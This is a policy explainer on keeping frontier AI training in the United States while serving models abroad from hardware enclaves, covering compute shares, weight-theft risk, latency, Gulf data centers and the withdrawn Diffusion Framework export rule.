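# Training frontier AI in the United States and serving it abroad inside secure enclaves

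## Training, inference and why their location matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few companies that build them. Building one produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. Inference is the computation that runs the model with the weights fixed, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Running inference to provide output to users is usually called serving. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model, whether or not its developer agrees.

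Training and serving can happen in different buildings, and in different countries. Taken together, some proposals from US policy groups would have frontier models trained only in the United States, or there and in its closest allies. Data centers elsewhere would only serve the finished models, and the foreign companies running the machines would be unable to read the weights. Protecting the weights this way depends on enclaves, which are hardware-isolated environments whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read. Before the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights, it checks an attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating which chip and which software are running inside.

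Nobody seems to have proposed all of this in one document. The clearest case for the training half is *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while partners elsewhere get "subfrontier" amounts of computing. CNAS also backs privacy-preserving technology, but to address partners' worries about their sovereignty, not to hide American model weights from them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) leaves open which workloads may run in which countries and promises further papers on the question over nine months.

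### From pretraining to serving

Where the weights are, and who can get at them, changes as a model moves through its stages.

Pretraining starts with a model whose weights are random numbers. Software feeds the model text, the model predicts the next piece of it, and the software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over trillions of words. During the run, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates, and the software periodically saves all the weights to storage as a checkpoint. A checkpoint from late in the run is already a working model. The developer's engineers can access it, and in principle the people who administer the machines and the building can too.

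In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as proofs or programming problems, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage consists largely of generating these attempts, called rollouts, which is a form of inference. The cost estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, assume that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 percent in pretraining, because inference uses the hardware less fully.

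Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference, which the whole arrangement depends on. Typically, some machines use a copy of the current weights to generate rollouts, while others compute the updates and send back new weights. The two groups don't have to be in the same building, so a foreign data center that only runs fixed weights, and periodically receives a new set, could be doing part of a training run.

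Fine-tuning is a smaller amount of further training on chosen examples, used to adjust how a model responds or suit it to a particular kind of work. Developers do it before release, either before or after reinforcement learning, and customers sometimes pay for more of it later. It counts as training because it changes the weights, though it may need only a few machines. When a customer orders it through a cloud company, that company's servers may hold a version of the weights that exists nowhere else.

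When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the developer sends the finished file to every data center that will serve the model. There, each group of chips that answers queries loads a complete copy. A copy at a small serving site is worth as much to a thief as the original. The technicians with physical access to a copy now work in many buildings, some of which may have no staff from the developer.

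Developers already accept a domestic version of this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through interfaces that they host themselves, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may lack operational control over the machines. Epoch AI estimates that such third-party serving used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025; the machines Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. However, the companies holding these copies are American and have large businesses that a leak would damage.

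Serving users from nearby reduces delay, and Brookings points out that it also improves performance and lowers bandwidth costs, while training can happen more or less anywhere with enough power and chips. This is a good reason to run models abroad for chat and speech. It is a weaker reason for agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) observes that agents may run with no user waiting for a reply, in which case a fraction of a second hardly matters. For that kind of work, the reason to use a foreign site has to be cheap energy, available capital or a host state's insistence on having the machines in its territory.

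### How the computing divides

The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5×10^26 floating-point operations, which are elementary additions and multiplications. Analysts often measure computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At its full rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to complete that run. A hundred thousand would need about a month, and longer in practice because chips run well below their rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models have probably used more than Grok 4, though their developers have not disclosed how much.

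The most useful single figure for the share of computing that goes to inference is for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development, with a larger share going to research the year before. OpenAI's total capacity about tripled over 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, so the amount used for inference grew very fast.

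Sources cited by Brookings disagree about whether the same shift is happening across the industry. The IEA says AI energy use has already "shifted decisively from training to inference". The consultancy McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference would overtake training only from 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI concluded in August 2025 that the trend was unclear, because higher demand might also lead developers to train larger models.

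The IEA's report gives some reason for caution about its verdict. Elsewhere in the report, the IEA supposes ten billion AI queries a day at a generous one watt-hour each, which comes to about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1 percent of what data centers consume. Text queries on that scale therefore account for very little of the capacity that companies are building. The companies that publish energy use per query have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between training and the various kinds of inference.

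Anthropic's figures show the opposite of OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that serving customers took at most 27 percent of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Spending on serving still more than doubled, to $2.38 billion, but research spending grew faster. Anthropic says customers wanted more computing than it could supply. The research figure also includes Anthropic's internal use of its model Claude, which is technically inference.

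Inference is growing quickly in absolute terms, but its share varies considerably by company and by who is counting. This ambiguity matters for policy. Epoch AI finds that final training runs take a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments, test runs and data generation make up much of the remainder. A rule that kept only the final run in the United States would still let developers do most of the work behind a frontier model abroad. Brookings uses a broader definition of frontier development that includes inference for research.

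### Developer, cloud company, operator, host

AI developers seldom own the computers they use to make their models' weights. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and together with Microsoft they sell it computing capacity, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes. Anthropic now also plans data centers of its own, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

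The operator is the company that runs a data center and has physical access to its machines. Abroad, the operator may be an American cloud company or a local one, such as Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up. Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute. That is about as much power as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

The host state is the country where the data center is located, and its government has powers that do not depend on who the operator is. Brookings warns that host governments may have legal authority to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies have intelligence and legal systems that do not always fit American interests. Using an American operator therefore denies a local operator access to the machines, but the host's courts and police keep their powers. If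 the operator is local, and especially if the state owns it, it may be hard to distinguish from the host state.

An enclave is supposed to help in both cases. If it works, an operator under a court order to surrender the weights can hand over only encrypted data. The developer also no longer has to trust the operator's staff with the contents of memory, though it still relies on them to keep the machines running and has to trust the company that made the chip.

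Host governments may want to do more than run inference. The Middle East Institute, in a report that favours a US–Gulf partnership, envisages a Gulf network that could train frontier models as well as run inference for emerging markets.

### What each half protects

A government that worries about frontier AI abroad may fear losing any of four assets. The most obvious is the weights, because whoever takes them has the finished model. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists weights as an object of export control separate from chips and large computing clusters, and the Diffusion Framework, the short-lived US export rule of January 2025, covered both weights and chips. The second asset is training methods, the code, data recipes and know-how behind the weights, with which a rival could build the next model as well as run the current one. The third is first access, the period in which only the developer,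 and perhaps its government, can use a new capability, study it and prepare defences against it. CNAS gives a similar reason for keeping frontier training close, which is to "identify, leverage, and secure" the most important new capabilities. The fourth asset is the chips.

| Asset | Training at home | Enclaves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keeps unfinished and unreleased models at home; does nothing for copies sent abroad | Should keep those copies unreadable to operator and host |
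| Training methods | Keeps training code, data and logs off foreign machines | Can hide the serving software; adds little else |
| First access | The new model exists at home first | None; the head start shrinks once foreign users have the model |
| Chips | Keeps the training clusters at home | None |

Location protects the methods only partly, because people who know them can share them and a model's outputs reveal some of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well. CNAS reports that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either through distillation (training a new model on another model's outputs) or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Neither route would have required access to a data center. An enclave would not have hindered distillation, because the model's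 answers have to leave the enclave for the service to be useful.

Of the items in the table, the chips are the least protected. Serving a model abroad requires placing advanced chips there, and chips that serve frontier models can generally train models too. An enclave protects what is in a chip's memory, but it does not stop the operator from ending the American service and using the chips for something else, or from removing them from the building. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. Some smuggling probably happens already. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but this is not proof, because two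 countries' trade statistics can disagree for other reasons.

Secure enclaves do not protect against physical attacks, such as the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Keeping training in the United States limits the loss, because a strike on a serving site abroad destroys chips and interrupts service, but the developer still has the weights elsewhere. Brookings is more worried about training clusters, which are expensive and slow to rebuild. If enough of them were abroad, the United States might be drawn into new commitments to defend them.

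## The case for splitting training from serving

### Who proposes what

Janet Egan's CNAS report makes the fullest argument for keeping frontier training in the United States or with its closest allies. The only allies she would rely on for it are Australia and the United Kingdom, which already share submarine and defence technology with the United States under the AUKUS pact. A frontier training run may produce unexpected capabilities, including dangerous ones, and she wants only trusted governments involved when that happens.

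Egan's proposal resembles the split, but it limits how much computing a partner gets rather than what the partner may do with it. It would let a Gulf state train anything a subfrontier cluster can train. Under the split, the same state could host a much larger cluster, but only to run finished models. A government could impose either limit alone or both together.

Brookings sorts foreign sites by the work they do, who operates them and how closely the host state's aims match those of the United States. It has not yet recommended where any kind of work should go.

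Jang, a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, supports the enclave half of the proposal but takes no position on where training should happen. In December 2025 the Commerce Department was collecting comments on its programme for exporting American AI. In *American AI Exports Program Comments*, Jang (2025) urged it to consider whether the chips in an export package can keep model weights encrypted while processing them. She was referring to the riskiest deployments, where a local operator or the state can access the machines.

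No published proposal seems to combine Jang's half with Egan's. The Diffusion Framework probably came closest. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it aimed to keep the largest clusters and most powerful systems in the United States and a few close allies while letting most trade continue. It also set security conditions for exporting model weights.

Anyone defending the split therefore has to put the argument together from parts. It needs four premises:

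1. Training is more sensitive than serving.
2. Training depends less on where it happens.
3. Serving from foreign sites brings real benefits.
4. Enclaves make those sites safe enough.

Whether enclaves are safe enough is mostly an engineering question. The other premises are about strategy and economics, and all of them are open to serious objections.

### Is training more sensitive?

The Carnegie Endowment set out the usual case in 2024, drawing on a memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A host state with physical access to a training site could steal training data and algorithmic insights as well as weights. If its officials thought a major breakthrough was close, they could seize the site, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Carnegie notes that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014–15 and stole sensitive information, and expects such operations to be easier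 on Saudi soil. Egan adds that developers use a new model internally before they release it, partly to help build the next one. A spy at the training site could therefore see capabilities that customers don't have yet.

People who work on protecting weights sometimes consider inference riskier than training. *CloakLM* (2026), which presents a method for disguising how weights are laid out in a chip's memory, treats inference as a high-risk phase. Training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while inference runs on rented chips in shared data centers, in many places at once, and the same weights stay there through millions of requests.

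The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies the same isolation requirements to training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals, because all of them need direct access to the weights. SL5 is the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and it is meant to withstand the most capable states. The standard requires all such work to run in a "Weight Enclave", which here means an isolated network inside a single facility, not a protected region of a chip.

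These views can be reconciled. As an invented example, suppose a training site has a 2 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and each of ten serving sites has an independent 1 percent chance. The chance that at least one serving site loses them is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent, almost five times the risk at the training site, even though each serving site has only half that site's risk. A theft from the training site would still be worse, because the thief might also get the methods and an unreleased model.

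The premise is right about what a training site contains, but that doesn't mean weights are most likely to leak from there. A developer that trains at home and sends copies of its weights to ten foreign buildings has protected its methods but made its weights easier to steal, unless the enclaves work.

Enclaves could in principle protect a model at every stage, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes inference as the easier case. Using enclaves for training requires bigger changes to the infrastructure and makes it harder for engineers to find faults in a run. Jang notes that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 does not yet support large-scale training at full performance, although the newer Blackwell chips do better. A developer training abroad would therefore have to accept weaker protection or slower work. This favours the split, though better hardware could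 remove the difference between training and inference.

People also disagree about how long the location of training will matter. Carnegie describes a "control" camp, which expects sudden breakthroughs within a few years and thinks even a short lead is worth protecting. A second, "diffusion" camp expects AI to spread slowly, more like electricity than the atomic bomb. If the second camp is right, countries will gain most by using AI widely, and the location of the training clusters matters less.

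Egan cites research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, which gives some idea of how long a lead might last. At that rate, after two years a cluster one-eighth the size could train an equally capable model in the same time. Her subfrontier partners could eventually match today's frontier models on their own machines, though frontier models would have improved by then.

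### Can training stay at home?

Training can run anywhere with enough power and chips, including Abu Dhabi. If power is cheaper and quicker to get there, developers will want to train there, and a rule that keeps training in the United States will raise their costs and delay their training.

Egan cites an Institute for Progress forecast that training a leading model will need 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, and a RAND forecast that it could need 8. Data centers in Virginia already wait four to seven years for a grid connection, and new high-voltage lines can take a decade or more to approve. Local opposition is also growing. Brookings finds that counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centers, legislators have introduced bipartisan bills for statewide ones, and governors are turning to taxes on data centers' energy use.

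The outlook for the United States is mixed. Egan told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the American build-up was starting to stall, but Brookings wrote a year later that the country has one of the world's fastest rates of bringing power to new sites. Developers are increasingly building power plants beside their data centers, which lets them avoid waiting for a grid connection, though they must still compete for gas turbines.

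Moving some serving abroad could free power for training at home, but only if the foreign sites replace American ones. If OpenAI had moved all of its inference abroad in 2025, it would have freed roughly half of its 1.9 gigawatts, or less than 1 gigawatt, compared with the 5 gigawatts forecast for a single training run in 2030. Serving will have grown by 2030, so the gain could be larger.

Building abroad could also make the domestic shortage last longer. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* argues that companies able to build in the Gulf will press less for faster permits in the United States. It suggests requiring the large cloud companies to keep a high proportion of their AI chips in the United States, or making later stages of the Gulf deals depend on equal progress at home. The same worry applies to splitting training from serving, since a developer that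 can serve its foreign customers from Abu Dhabi has less reason to lobby for new power lines in Virginia.

Another option is to spread a training run over several American sites, so that no single site needs 5 gigawatts. This conflicts with the strictest security advice. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* forbids direct network links between Weight Enclaves in different facilities and requires large transfers to be made on encrypted physical media. A training run that constantly exchanges updates could hardly work under those rules, and the standard lists geographically distributed training as a key open question.

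Egan's own answer to the power shortage is to use allies. Australia has plenty of land and sunshine, exports more than two-thirds of the energy it produces, and has hosted the joint intelligence facility at Pine Gap under a treaty with the United States since 1966. Britain would contribute mainly researchers and its AI Security Institute, because it has high energy costs and slow permitting of its own.

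### How much does serving abroad gain?

The benefit people mention most often is lower latency, the delay between sending a request and getting a response. Brookings gives no figures for it, but distance sets a minimum. Abu Dhabi is about 11,300 kilometres from northern Virginia, and light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes at least 56.5 milliseconds each way, or 113 milliseconds for a round trip.

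Real cables don't follow the shortest path, and the equipment along the way adds delay. Doubling the minimum to 226 milliseconds is a reasonable allowance for this, but it is an assumption. The other assumptions are that a model writes 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second and that a text answer is 500 tokens long.

| Use | Delay from distance | Time without it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
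| Text answer over an open connection | 0.23 s | 10 s | 2% |
| Text answer over a new connection (three round trips) | 0.68 s | 10 s | 7% |
| Spoken reply that starts after half a second | 0.23 s | 0.5 s | 45% |
| One-hour agent task with 200 requests to a database in Abu Dhabi | 45 s | 3,600 s | 1% |

Distance adds one small delay to a text answer, rather than a delay for every word, because the model keeps writing while its earlier words are still crossing the ocean. For most text and agent work, users in Abu Dhabi would barely notice whether the model was running in their city or in Virginia. The delay matters more in speech, where people notice a pause of a quarter of a second at every turn.

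Law is a better reason to serve models abroad. Some governments require certain data to stay in the country, so a model hosted elsewhere can't lawfully process it, however fast the connection is. Egan also describes a broader fear among foreign customers that American cloud companies will expose their data to American surveillance or courts. A local data center doesn't solve this if an American company runs it, but encryption that hides the customer's data from the company might.

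Some governments are considering "data embassies", where computers on one country's soil fall under another country's law. Saudi Arabia has moved towards treating foreign companies' systems this way, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. Estonia already has a data embassy in Luxembourg. According to EnterpriseAM, a data center there holds copies of Estonia's main government databases, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter it without Estonian approval.

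The Gulf states would like similar arrangements for backing up their own data abroad. Jesse Marks, a consultant who spoke to EnterpriseAM, thinks it is a lot to ask a country to host sensitive work that it can't see and doesn't own. Under the split, American developers would ask this of Gulf states.

The remaining argument is about China. Carnegie says inference may need fewer cutting-edge chips than frontier training, so China could plausibly compete in inference before it competes in training. A government might prefer a local Chinese provider to a distant American one because it would get better service and more control. Replacing data centers is expensive, so whoever builds first may keep the market for a long time. Egan's example is Huawei, which still supplies about 30 percent of the world's telecommunications equipment despite years of American campaigning against it. *U.S. AI Statecraft*,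 from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says one aim of the 2025 deals was to get the Gulf to build on American rather than Chinese technology.

How urgent this is depends on how many chips China can export. Just Security wrote in 2025 that China was expected to make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, probably fewer than Chinese companies wanted. The United States was preparing to let the UAE alone buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and those chips were more advanced. The first announced foreign deployment of Huawei's AI chips, in Malaysia, involved just 3,000. Chinese production has presumably grown since, but at 2025 volumes China couldn't have replaced American suppliers in the Gulf.

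China may not need to export chips to compete, because some Chinese developers publish their weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of these developers, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its Kimi K3 model. A government with American chips could run that model itself.

*Sovereign by necessity?* distinguishes between depending on a service that a foreign company operates and holding a model that can run under national control. American serving sites abroad offer only the first, even if they are in the host country's capital city. They may still win customers by offering a better model, but they won't satisfy a government that mainly wants control, because it can't open the enclave.

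### Losing a site

Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon facilities on March 1, 2026, so the risk of building abroad is no longer theoretical. Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and its fire suppression systems caused water damage. EnterpriseAM reports that two of the facilities are in the UAE. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted Amazon's site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

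In September, six months later, EnterpriseAM reported that Amazon had said it could not restore access to resources and data held only in one of its UAE zones (a zone is one or more data centers that share a location). Marks says a large cloud company can move services to another data center with relative ease after a strike. That only helps with data that has a copy elsewhere.

If the local site is lost, the developer still has its weights at home, but its customers could lose their records, their agents' working files, and any version of the model they had fine-tuned locally. A data-residency law is the legal requirement that most clearly justifies a local site, but it can also make the loss harder to recover from. If the law forbids copies outside the country and the country has only a few data centers, all the copies may be within range of the same attack.

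Losing a training site would usually do the developer more harm than losing a serving site. If a company spreads its serving evenly over ten sites, a strike on one removes a tenth of its serving capacity, and the others can take some of the traffic. But if only one cluster is large enough for a training run, a strike on it stops the run. The developer can resume from its last checkpoint, if it kept a copy elsewhere, but only after finding or building another cluster of that size.

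This comparison depends on the serving sites being small. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the Institute for Progress expects a leading training run to need in 2030. Losing it would be a disaster even if no models were trained there. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 planned, EnterpriseAM reports. Concrete, jamming equipment and air defences can reduce the danger of an attack, but Brookings doubts that they can reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

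### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train and serve at home, with remote access for foreign users | Fewest places from which to steal weights | Loses customers who must have local machines; needs all the power at home |
| Train at home, serve abroad from enclaves | Reaches those customers and keeps training methods at home | Puts weights in foreign buildings and relies on enclaves to protect them |
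| Train in the United States and its closest allies | More land and power for training | Places training methods under allied governments' laws |
| Train anywhere that meets security conditions | Cheapest and fastest power, with foreign capital | Puts weights, methods and unreleased models within a host state's reach |

One argument for keeping both training and serving at home comes from treaty verification rather than the usual debate about exports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Monitoring inference is hard because inspectors would have to cover every running copy of a model. One solution is to confine the weights to the data center where the developer trained the model and perhaps a few others. Each additional serving site makes inspection harder.

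Remote access also looks better once the delay is calculated, because most text and agent work loses little when served from across an ocean. The extra risk of the split therefore has to be justified by the customers that remote access can't reach and any power the split frees at home. A developer could serve most foreign users from the United States and send copies of its model abroad only where a law or a major contract requires it. That would put far fewer copies abroad than building wherever there is demand.

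Training in allied countries is largely compatible with either approach to serving. Egan proposes a set of joint projects under AUKUS. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier AI in one public-private project. Other countries would need certified regulation of frontier AI before they could import advanced chips. The paper argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and secure than one led by a company or a single state. However, rival American developers would have to agree to share the project, and none of them has an obvious commercial reason to do so.

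The most permissive arrangement may be closer to what is happening in the Gulf. When the Commerce Department announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, it said the campus would support "regional computation demand", which sounds like serving. But Just Security reports that an unnamed administration official said the deal could put the world's most powerful AI training facility in the UAE by 2029. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, said foreign subsidies had previously drawn flat-screen, semiconductor and solar manufacturing out of the United States. He doubted that Americans would keep much control over computers thousands of miles away.

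Security conditions are meant to address that doubt. Carnegie's examples include reporting AI incidents, checking the identity of customers and keeping registers of chips. The United States can enforce them by threatening to withhold the next shipment, which works as long as the host needs more American chips and can't buy comparable ones from China.

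## Rules that could keep frontier training in the United States

The Commerce Department issued the Diffusion Framework in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It is still the most complete attempt to set out where companies may train frontier models and where they may send the weights. Commerce never enforced it, but anyone drafting rules today to keep training in the United States while allowing models to be served abroad would probably start from its text.

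The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, explained the department's reasoning in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It wanted companies to build the largest training clusters only in low-risk countries and to store the most advanced weights abroad only under strict security. It accepted that American developers might have to keep models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also wanted time to study each generation of models and prepare safeguards before the weights spread, which is the argument for first access.

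### Which weights the rule covered

The Framework added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods and technology that need export licences. The entry covered model weights that developers had not published, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing data did not. Grok 4, trained with about 5×10^26 operations, would have exceeded the threshold.

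The bureau used training compute as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. A fixed threshold becomes a less reliable proxy as training becomes more efficient. At the rate of improvement that Egan cites, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth as many and would not need a licence.

The rule exempted published models and versions of them that had been trained further, up to a limit of at least 2×10^25 extra operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, because there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The control would therefore have loosened whenever someone released a stronger open model, apparently even if the developer was Chinese, like Moonshot.

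Sending covered weights to any country required a licence. Commerce would presume denial if the recipient was headquartered anywhere other than the United States or 18 listed partners. Twelve of the partners are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.

The rule also applied to the weights of a covered model trained abroad if the developer used chips subject to US export controls, which include Nvidia's advanced chips. For example, an Emirati company that trained a closed model with 2×10^26 operations in Abu Dhabi would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a Saudi customer. Further training on other chips would not have removed the weights from US jurisdiction.

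A broad exception let companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country send covered weights without a licence to their own operations almost anywhere, except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. It applied only if they met conditions on how they stored the weights.

### Security conditions for weights abroad

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the storage conditions in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The building had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a roving guard at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. The company had to vet its staff and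 run a programme to detect insider threats.

Other conditions required the company to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the company had to work out the rate at which the interface needed to send out data, and cap it at that rate. If the weights could leak out within six months at the permitted rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for inference or fine-tuning.

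By a rough calculation, that six-month threshold is so low that almost any busy serving site would have come under the narrow-interface condition. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, sending them out over six months requires only about 63 kilobytes per second. A site that serves 1,000 people at once, with 50 tokens per second each and four bytes per token, sends out about 200 kilobytes per second.

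None of these conditions mentions enclaves, although they incorporate several outside security standards. A vetted administrator at a compliant site might still have been able to read the weights in memory. The Framework relied instead on choosing trustworthy operators and inspecting their buildings.

### How much computing could go abroad

The Framework also limited where companies could put their chips. A company from the United States or a partner country could apply to become a "universal validated end user", which would let it ship chips to its own data centers in most of the world under a single authorisation. In return, it had to accept these limits:

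- It could put no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners.
- It could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.
- If it was an American company, it could put no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

The percentages applied to chips that the company, its parent and its subsidiaries owned. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so the limits would have fallen mainly on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The limits would also have ruled out a deal as large as the one Washington later discussed with the UAE, unless many companies shared it. A single company would have had to own more than seven million comparable chips to put 500,000 in the UAE.

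A local company such as Humain could apply for a national version of the same status, which the bureau could make conditional on an agreement between the two governments. This version set an absolute limit on computing in each country, equal to roughly 40,000 Nvidia H100s in early 2025 and rising to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these limits to keep such companies about 12 months behind the clusters it expected frontier training to need.

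Both kinds of validated company also had to agree not to train a covered model, "in whole or in part", outside the United States and its partners without the bureau's permission. They also could not rent out computers, wherever located, for a company from outside that group to train one. They could still sell access to models and rent out machines for inference. In the text, Commerce also promised not to restrict inference abroad unless it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

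This is very close to the split, but the ban had a large gap. Validated companies could fine-tune a covered model anywhere they were authorised to operate, using up to 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. For a model trained with as many operations as Grok 4, the allowance comes to 1.25×10^26 operations, which is more than the 10^26 that made a model subject to control. The provision does not mention reinforcement learning, so a developer could have argued that a long reinforcement learning run in Abu Dhabi was just fine-tuning.

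### Foreign customers renting American machines

Model weights can leave the United States even if the machines that trained them stay. A Saudi company could rent a cluster in Virginia, train a model on it and download the weights. The Framework addressed this with a "red flag", the bureau's term for a warning sign that an exporter must investigate before going ahead with a deal.

The warning sign applied whenever a cloud company rented out computing to help train a covered model for a customer based outside the United States and its partners. The company then had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the company could apply for a licence itself or tell the customer to get one. A company that ignored the sign risked liability for aiding an illegal export.

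This did not ban the rental outright. A customer that promised to keep its weights in Virginia could apparently have trained there and served its users from there. The cloud company would largely have had to trust that promise, because copying a file out of the country is much easier than shipping a rack of chips.

### One company, two Gulf states

Suppose an American company owns the equivalent of one million H100s. It wants to train its next frontier model in the UAE, where it can get power quickly, and serve it from Saudi Arabia. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) puts the UAE in the Framework's "middle tier", between the close partners and the embargoed countries. Saudi Arabia is also in this tier.

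The company would first have obtained universal status and told the bureau about each new site 180 days before shipping any chips. It could then have put up to 70,000 H100s in each country. That many H100s would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about six weeks at their full rated speed, or in about four months at a third of that speed. The 7 percent limit would therefore not have prevented the company from training a frontier model in the UAE.

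Under the training ban, the company would have had to move the run to the United States or a partner country, such as Norway, unless the bureau gave permission. It could still have used the UAE site to train models below 10^26 operations, to fine-tune the finished model or to serve it.

Serving from Saudi Arabia would have been straightforward if the company ran the site itself and met the storage conditions. The exception would not have applied if Humain owned and operated the site, so the company would have needed a licence to hand over the weights. Commerce would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial, even if an enclave kept Humain from reading the weights.

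| Activity | Diffusion Framework | The split |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training in France or South Korea | Allowed | Forbidden if only the United States and its closest allies may train |
| Frontier training in the Gulf | Forbidden to validated companies without permission | Forbidden |
| Fine-tuning a frontier model in the Gulf | Allowed, up to 25% of the original training | Forbidden |
| Serving from an American company's own Gulf site | Allowed, with or without an enclave | Allowed from an enclave |
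| Serving from a site that a Gulf company owns and runs | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Allowed from an enclave |
| Keeping 60% of an American company's chips abroad for serving | Forbidden to validated companies | Allowed |

The Framework restricted training less than the split would, but it was much stricter about who could hold the weights. Its strictness about local operators was partly unnecessary if enclaves work as intended, but if they don't, the split would put American weights in the buildings the Framework tried to keep them out of.

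### Why the rule never applied

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, or with some of its security conditions until January 2026. The chip and software industries objected at once. In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that the rule could break up supply chains and discourage foreigners from using American technology. He urged the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it. Nvidia's Ned Finkle said the rule would not improve American security.

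In May 2025, shortly before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Much like the industry, it argued that the requirements would have burdened American companies and held back innovation. It also said the rule would have offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. These reasons don't bear on whether frontier training abroad is dangerous.

The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until Commerce formally removed it on November 19, 2026, through a new rule that tightened foreign access to American chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that rule deleted the 4E091 entry (the export control written for frontier weights), the provision on weights made abroad, the exception for companies from partner countries and the validated status for data centers.

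### Conditions on chip licences

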